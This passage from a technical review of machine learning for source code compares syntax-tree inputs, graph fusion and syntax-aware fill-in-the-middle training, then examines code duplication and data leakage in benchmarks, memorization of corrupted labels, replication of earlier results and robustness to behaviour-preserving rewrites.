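The partly rearranged format also improved results on a Java version of HumanEval, raising DeepSeek-Coder from 58.2 to 60.0 and Qwen2.5 from 58.5 to 61.0 with no increase in length. The results suggest that large models may not need a full syntax tree to gain from grammar. Putting the symbols in a more predictable order seems to help them at least as much as a full tree. There appears to be no published test of either format in models above 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that Zhang and colleagues had the resources to train.

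### Tests that found no gain, or a doubtful one

With a larger model and a different task, trees made no difference. Dong, Zhao and Harvey (2026), in *Code vs Serialized AST Inputs for LLM-Based Code Summarization*, adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to describe Python functions in one sentence. They trained it on 30,227 functions in each of four formats:

| Input | BLEU | Average length in tokens |
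|---|---|---|
| Source code | 23.48 | 118 |
| Tree with brackets | 23.22 | 659 |
| Tree with numbered nodes | 23.07 | 471 |
| Node types only, without names | 11.75 | 134 |

The full trees did as well as the source code, but they were 4 to 5.6 times as long and took about four times as long to train on. Removing the names halved the score, which matches the large loss in function naming when Chirkova and Troshin removed the values. In one case, the model described a method that deletes a file as removing a directory because the name `os.remove` was missing from its input.

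Dong and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned enough about syntax from plain code, or that it had learned the test functions themselves in pre-training. The adaptation may also have been too short, since the model processed at most 20 million tokens in a format that was new to it, compared with 10 billion in the GrammarCoder experiment. Even so, their result means that converting code to trees just before adapting a large model is unlikely to be worthwhile.

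A graph network attached to a language model seems to do far better, but the evidence has problems. Tiftikci, Sharifloo and Mezini (2026), in *Deep Graph-Language Fusion for Structure-Aware Code Generation*, added the output of a small GNN to the token vectors in the model's last decoder layer:

```
new vector = Transformer's vector + λ × GNN's vector
```

λ sets how much weight the graph gets. The researchers tested nine models with 139 to 285 million parameters on CONCODE, a dataset for generating Java code from descriptions. With the graph, CodeT5's exact match rose from 18.2% to 30.3%, and its BLEU from 42.7 to 60.0. Niu and colleagues measured an exact match of 19.92% for CodeT5 without a graph on the same dataset, so the baseline is plausible and the gain is very large.

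The result is also hard to explain. A function has no complete syntax tree while a model is still writing it. Tiftikci and colleagues hide the parts of the graph that lie outside the code written so far, but they list the handling of incomplete code as future work. If the graph still contained information about the finished answer, it would inflate the scores. The method also seems fragile, because adding a second GNN layer cut exact match from 17.5–20% to under 2%. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not execute any of the generated code.

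*CGBridge*, a system from December 2025, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate network to turn a code graph into extra input for it. According to *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), this raised the share of correct translations between programming languages by a relative 9.84% over the original model, which would take a model from 50% correct to about 55%. The researchers adapted the separate network to each task, while the original model had no such training, so the gain reflects task-specific training as well as the graph.

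Training small encoders on English descriptions of programs may help as much as training them on records of the programs' execution. *Synthetic Semantic Supervision for Contrastive Code Representation Learning in Small Transformers* (Paulsen, Papadakis and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a 125-million-parameter encoder trained on the same 18,000 C programs, one with execution records and the other with descriptions written by GPT-4o. The encoder trained on descriptions did better on two of five tasks, worse on one and about equally well on two. Descriptions are easier to produce for a much larger collection because execution records require running every program. With more data, the encoder trained on descriptions did better than the other on several tasks.

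### How current code models use syntax

Published recipes for recent code models use syntax to prepare the training data, but the network still receives text. Syntax is commonly used in fill-in-the-middle training, where a parser can choose which code the model must fill in. Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, turning 70% of the training examples into gap-filling tasks. In one version, the gaps were placed at random. In the other, 90% of the gaps covered complete pieces of the syntax tree, such as a condition or a block.

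These are the percentages of solutions that passed the tests. The last three rows come from SAFIM, a benchmark in which every gap is a complete syntactic unit:

| Test | Next token only, 1B | Random gaps, 1B | Syntactic gaps, 1B | Random gaps, 8B | Syntactic gaps, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 15.9 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| MBPP+ | 34.5 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Blocks of an algorithm | 26.5 | 28.2 | 33.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
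| Control-flow expressions | 31.0 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Calls to libraries | 48.1 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 70.3 |

Training on syntactic gaps gave better results than training on random ones on every test, by about four to seven points in the larger model. SAFIM favours syntactic training because its own gaps are similar. For a fairer test, the researchers had the models predict code that developers had added or changed in GitHub projects in early 2025. Training on syntactic gaps lowered the average prediction error per character by about 4% in the larger model, a small but consistent gain.

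The smaller model trained with syntactic gaps was no better at writing functions from descriptions than one trained only to predict the next token. Gong and colleagues note that a gain on this task would have been the strongest evidence for syntax. Syntactic gaps mainly prevented the damage that random gaps caused when they made up so much of the training.

Developers have adopted training on syntactic gaps. Qwen2.5-Coder's later training used them, and the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes gaps at several levels of the syntax tree, both within single files and with related code from the same project. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model pre-trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens. Its code data consists of raw source files, web pages with code, and derived text such as summaries, tests, commit messages and translations between programming languages,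 and the report lists no syntax trees. Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their training, so their use of structure is harder to check.

Structure above the level of a single function can also guide what goes into the training text and in what order. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives a recipe for preparing models to work as coding agents. The recipe keeps only projects in which at least 20% of the files import another file from the same project, then arranges the files in depth-first order along these imports, so that each file comes near the ones it depends on. An ordinary Transformer can then learn the connections between files that would otherwise be scattered through the text.

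An agent can also use the syntax tree while it works, without any change to the model. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives agents one tool for reading code and one for editing it, and both operate on nodes of the tree. To fix `total_length`, an agent could request that function by name and replace the whole function, without having to copy the old text exactly or count line numbers, which are two common sources of failed edits.

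## Duplicate code, data splits and repeated experiments

Programmers often copy files from one project to another, so collections of code from GitHub contain many copies. If one copy lands in the training set and another in the test set, a model can score well by repeating what it memorized. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how often this happens and how much it raises scores.

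### Finding the copies

Many copies differ slightly from the original, for example in a comment or a version number. Allamanis's tool therefore compares only the names and constants in two files. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the files share divided by the number that occur in either:

```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

The tool calculates the similarity of two files twice, first counting each different name or constant once and then counting every occurrence. It treats the files as duplicates if the first similarity is above 0.8 and the second is above 0.7. If someone copies a file with 50 different names and constants and changes four of the names, the two files share 46 of 54 items, so the first similarity is 0.85. If six names are changed, the files share 44 of 56 items, or 0.79, and the tool misses the copy. It also skips files with fewer than 20 names.

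Allamanis read 200 of the pairs that the tool reported, and all were real duplicates. This check can't reveal the copies that the tool missed, so the true rates may be higher than these:

| Collection | Surplus copies, % of files | Test files with a copy in training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Python150k | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| JavaScript150k | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Java-Small | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Java-Large | 20.2 | 24.1 |
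| Concode (single Java methods) | 68.7 | 77.8 |

The middle column is the share of files that would have to be deleted to leave one copy of each. The last column assumes a random split with 60% of the files in training. The creators of these collections had already tried to remove exact copies. In JavaScript, most of the remaining duplicates were different versions of the same file or configuration files with different settings.

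### How far scores fall

Allamanis then tested several models of the time twice, with and without the test files that had copies in training. The last column is for models trained on data without duplicates. "Completion" is next-token prediction in JavaScript, and PHOG and JsNice are systems without neural networks:

| Model and task | Test includes copies | Test without copies | Training without copies too |
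|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, completion, all tokens | 55.1 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Small neural network, completion, names only | 17.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| PHOG, completion, names only | 61.43 | 48.94 | 49.05 |
| PHOG, completion, text strings | 43.89 | 25.62 | 24.51 |
| code2vec, naming Java functions (F1) | 50.98 | 44.71 | 46.04 |
| JsNice, naming JavaScript variables | 55.04 | 34.44 | 29.41 |

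Accuracy falls most on names and strings. Many of them occur in only one file, so a model has little chance of predicting them unless it trained on a copy of that file. The small network's accuracy on names halves, while its accuracy on all tokens falls by only six points.

Larger models gain more from the copies. When Allamanis increased the length of the small network's vectors, the gap between the two test scores widened, presumably because the network used the extra room to memorize repeated files. This can distort a comparison between two designs. Suppose 24 of 100 test files have copies in training, as in JavaScript150k, and two models get these invented scores:

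```
           copied files   new files   reported score
model A         80%          50%      0.24 × 80  + 0.76 × 50 = 57.2
model B        100%          46%      0.24 × 100 + 0.76 × 46 = 59.0
```

Model B appears to be better by almost two points, but a programmer writing new code would be better off with model A.

Allamanis's experiments included no Transformers and did not test variable misuse. The only available data for that task was in C#, where just 0.5% of the test cases were duplicates. Some uses of a model also involve copied code. For example, JsNice suggests names for code stripped of its original names, and its users often submit bundles that include well-known public libraries. A test set without copies would be unrealistic for these users.

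### Splitting by repository

Files from one project resemble each other even when none is a copy. If an online shop's project uses `price_with_tax` in 30 files, a random split might put 20 in the training set and 10 in the test set. A model could then complete the name in the test files because it had learned it from the training files. It would not have this advantage on an unfamiliar project.

Splitting by repository puts all 30 files on the same side. It also lowers the share of Java-Large test files with a copy in training from 24.1% to 8.9%. The remaining copies exist because people copy files between projects or fork a project, which means copying all of it to another account. Chirkova and Troshin therefore removed duplicates as well as splitting by username. Some near-copies may have survived in their JavaScript data, because they relied on a list from Allamanis's tool, which could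 parse only 112,000 of the 150,000 files.

A test should match the tool's intended use, so a random split can still be right for a tool that a company trains on its own code and then uses on the same projects.

Chirkova and Troshin's results give a rough idea of how much a Transformer's scores drop on the cleaner split. With tree relative attention, their Python completion model had an MRR of 59.79 for values and 91.65 for types on the usual split. On their own split, the MRR for values fell 5.8 points to 54.00, while the MRR for types was almost unchanged at 91.36.

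Copied files can't explain the whole difference. If 8% of the test files had copies in training and the model predicted every value in them perfectly, the score would rise from 54.00 by 0.08 × 46, or about 3.7 points. The rest probably comes from names that files in the same project share, although the two experiments may also differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data.

A clean split doesn't help if the test code was in the pre-training data. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from code summarization. A function in the test set of a Python collection also occurs in CodeSearchNet, which CodeT5's developers used for pre-training. That pre-training included generating descriptions from code, so CodeT5 had probably trained on the function's description as well as its code. Models that reproduce fixes from bug-fixing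 benchmarks have the same advantage.

### Memorizing wrong answers

In *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021) tested how much these models can memorize by giving 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training examples wrong answers. In function naming, for example, they gave a function the name of another function chosen at random. Such names follow no pattern, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing them. The test data kept its correct answers.

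code2vec reached nearly the same training score with wrong names as with correct ones. code2seq, which has far fewer parameters, did not. Rabin and colleagues attribute this to size, but size can't be the whole explanation. On the largest collection, code2vec had about 92 parameters per method and still fitted the wrong names. On the smallest, code2seq had about 380 per method and didn't.

They also trained a Transformer, a GNN and GREAT on 1.8 million variable misuse examples. These models had between 26 and 41 million parameters but couldn't memorize the wrong labels. When at least 75% of the labels were wrong, the models answered "no bug" for every function. This made sense because the wrong label for a buggy function was always "no bug", while the wrong label for a clean function put a bug at a random place, which no model could predict.

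In another experiment, the researchers added hints to the code by replacing each misused variable with `BUGGY` and the correct variable with `TARGET`. When every training function contained these hints, the Transformer and the GNN quickly reached perfect training scores but did little better than chance on ordinary functions. This is an extreme case of the risk with planted bugs, which is that a model can learn to recognize any trace left by the planting.

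How unevenly the error was spread over the training examples was a better sign of how many answers in the training data were wrong than a large gap between training and test scores, the usual warning sign of memorization, which wasn't reliable. With correct answers, most examples become easy and a few stay hard, whereas with many wrong answers, nearly all stay hard. But recognising the difference required training the same model on both clean and corrupted data.

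Pre-trained models cope much better with wrong answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, tested this by having models sort Java programs by which of 250 programming problems they solve. They corrupted the training labels in two ways. Random errors gave a program any other label, while systematic errors always gave it the next label on the list. These are the percentages of correct answers on clean test data:

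| Model | Correct labels | 50% random errors | 40% systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 93.04 | 56.57 | 56.32 |
| GNN | 93.23 | 78.73 | 61.42 |
| CodeBERT | 98.05 | 96.05 | 85.58 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.26 | 96.48 | 87.85 |
| UniXcoder | 98.39 | 96.67 | 90.21 |

The last three models are pre-trained Transformers. Random errors do less harm than you would expect from their number, because they are spread over 249 wrong labels. Even when half of the labels are wrong, the correct label is still about 250 times as common as any particular wrong one. With 40% systematic errors, the correct label is only 1.5 times as common as a single wrong one.

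This may be why CodeBERT did worse on code search in Rabin and colleagues' experiments. Their version of the task has only two possible answers, so every error in the training data favours the same wrong answer. CodeBERT fitted the corrupted training data almost as well as the clean data, but its accuracy on clean validation data fell.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to pre-training. But the pre-trained models are also about 18 times as large as the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pre-training from that of size. The results still show that large models don't necessarily memorize errors.

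### Rebuilding earlier models

Researchers sometimes rebuild a published model and train it on the original data to check that their own version works. Chirkova and Troshin did this with the completion models of Kim and colleagues and with the plain Transformer that Hellendoorn and colleagues trained on variable misuse. The BugLab team did it with GREAT. All the models below handle Python:

| Model | Measure | Original | Rebuilt |
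|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, no position information | MRR, values | 58.0 | 59.66 |
| Completion, no position information | MRR, types | 87.3 | 89.16 |
| Completion, tree relative attention | MRR, values | 58.8 | 59.79 |
| Completion, tree relative attention | MRR, types | 91.9 | 91.65 |
| Plain Transformer, variable misuse | Joint accuracy | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| GREAT, 6 layers, variable misuse | Bugs located | 86.14 | 86.10 |
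| GREAT, 6 layers, variable misuse | Correct repair chosen | 85.85 | 89.69 |
| GREAT, 10 layers, variable misuse | Bugs located | 87.61 | 89.04 |

Every reproduced score is within 4.5 points of the original, and most are within two. Chirkova and Troshin call 64.4 and 67.7 close. Their model received only names and constants, without keywords or punctuation, which may explain the lower score. For function naming, they used another team's published code and confirmed that it reproduced the published numbers on that team's data.

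Repeated experiments can produce scores close to the originals and still change a conclusion. In the original experiments, tree relative attention raised the MRR by 4.6 points for types and 0.8 for values. In the rebuilt versions, the gains were 2.5 and 0.1. On types, the models with tree attention scored about the same as before, so the smaller gain comes from a better baseline.

On Chirkova and Troshin's cleaner split, the same mechanism beat the model without position information by 0.9 points on values. Across three experiments, the gain on values has ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points, which is too small for a programmer to notice. The gain on types is more robust, since tree attention beat even sequential relative attention on the cleaner split.

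Reproducing a result shows that the new code works like the old code, but not that the conclusion holds on other data. GREAT is the clearest example, since it performed worse than a GNN on the BugLab team's own set of bugs. Retraining can also change a model's standing, as it did when Niu and colleagues retrained T5-learning.

There appears to be no published direct replication of Chirkova and Troshin's comparison. The closest is a partial one by Li, Qi and colleagues (2022). *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* compares absolute and relative positions on code completion, using different data, from CodeSearchNet. On unmodified code, relative positions raised the MRR of models that receive tokens from 63.3 to 64.5 in Python and from 69.4 to 70.4 in Java. For models that receive a flattened tree, the gain was only 0.2 points in each language.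 All four results agree with Chirkova and Troshin's 2021 ranking, but the study didn't include tree attention or GNNs.

### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Li and colleagues ran this comparison as part of a robustness test. They rewrote the test programs in ways meant to preserve behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and measured how far the scores fell. They used 27 kinds of rewrite for Java and 24 for Python. The table shows the relative fall (%) in completion MRR for models with absolute positions, with negative values marking a rise.

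| Kind of rewrite | Tokens, Java | Tokens, Python | Tree, Java | Tree, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and `if` blocks | 0.81 | 0.65 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Statements, such as `x += 1` to `x = x + 1` | 1.66 | 1.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Single tokens, such as `True` to `1` | 1.02 | 3.19 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Adding or deleting code or comments | 10.62 | 12.45 | 3.31 | 1.59 |
| Renaming | 9.54 | 8.73 | 8.81 | 6.23 |

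The models with trees lost less in every row, although the trees helped little against renaming. The biggest difference is in the fourth row. An extra statement near the top of a program changes the absolute position of everything after it but leaves most distances between neighbouring tokens unchanged. With relative positions, the models that receive tokens lost only 5.37% in Java and 3.65% in Python. Relative positions made almost no further difference to the models with trees.

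Part of the fall may come from how completion is scored rather than from the models' understanding of the original code. A completion score averages over a program's tokens, so if it includes the inserted ones, it will fall because meaningless code is hard to predict.

On code search, the tree helped much less. In Python, the score fell by an average of 14.47% with tokens and 14.32% with the tree. Inserting unrelated code at the start of a Python function cut the score by 88% with tokens and 86% with the tree, while inserting it at the end cut the score by only 11% and 9%.

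Some of the rewrites on Li and colleagues' list change a program's behaviour. One removes print statements. Another turns integer variables into floating-point ones, so dividing 7 by 2 in Java gives 3.5 instead of 3. This matters most in tests of bug detection, because the model's answer should change if a rewrite breaks the program.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found that code rewrites meant to preserve behaviour often change it. They collected 94 such rewrites from 28 publications, 19 of which shared their code. Four of those 19 offered several rewrites for C and C++, the languages of the researchers' test data, which gave them 39 to try. They applied each one to real functions and read up to 20 of the results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what a function did, which left 16.

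One faulty rewrite moved the declaration of a loop variable into the loop, so the variable no longer existed when a later loop used it. Other rewrites failed on C functions that contained assembly code, a case the developers of the rewrites had apparently not considered. The 16 rewrites that passed may still contain errors, since 20 examples can miss a rare case.

Hort and colleagues worked on defect detection (deciding whether a function has a security vulnerability), which is not one of the three tasks in the 2021 study. Their 23 failures therefore don't show that 23 of the 39 rewrites would fail on Python or Java. But many robustness studies borrow rewrites from one another, so a mistake in one can easily spread.

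Even the 16 rewrites that passed changed the answers of two fine-tuned models, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases. The researchers hoped to use this by taking a model's majority answer across several versions of the same function, but accuracy fell. VulBERTa was right on 64.71% of the original functions and on at most 51.43% with majority voting. About 54% of the functions in the whole collection have no vulnerability, so always answering "not vulnerable" would probably have been more accurate than the majority vote.

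Wrong labels in the Devign collection limit what any model can score on it. Wang and colleagues cite a manual check of 70 functions labelled "vulnerable", in which 20% of the labels were wrong.
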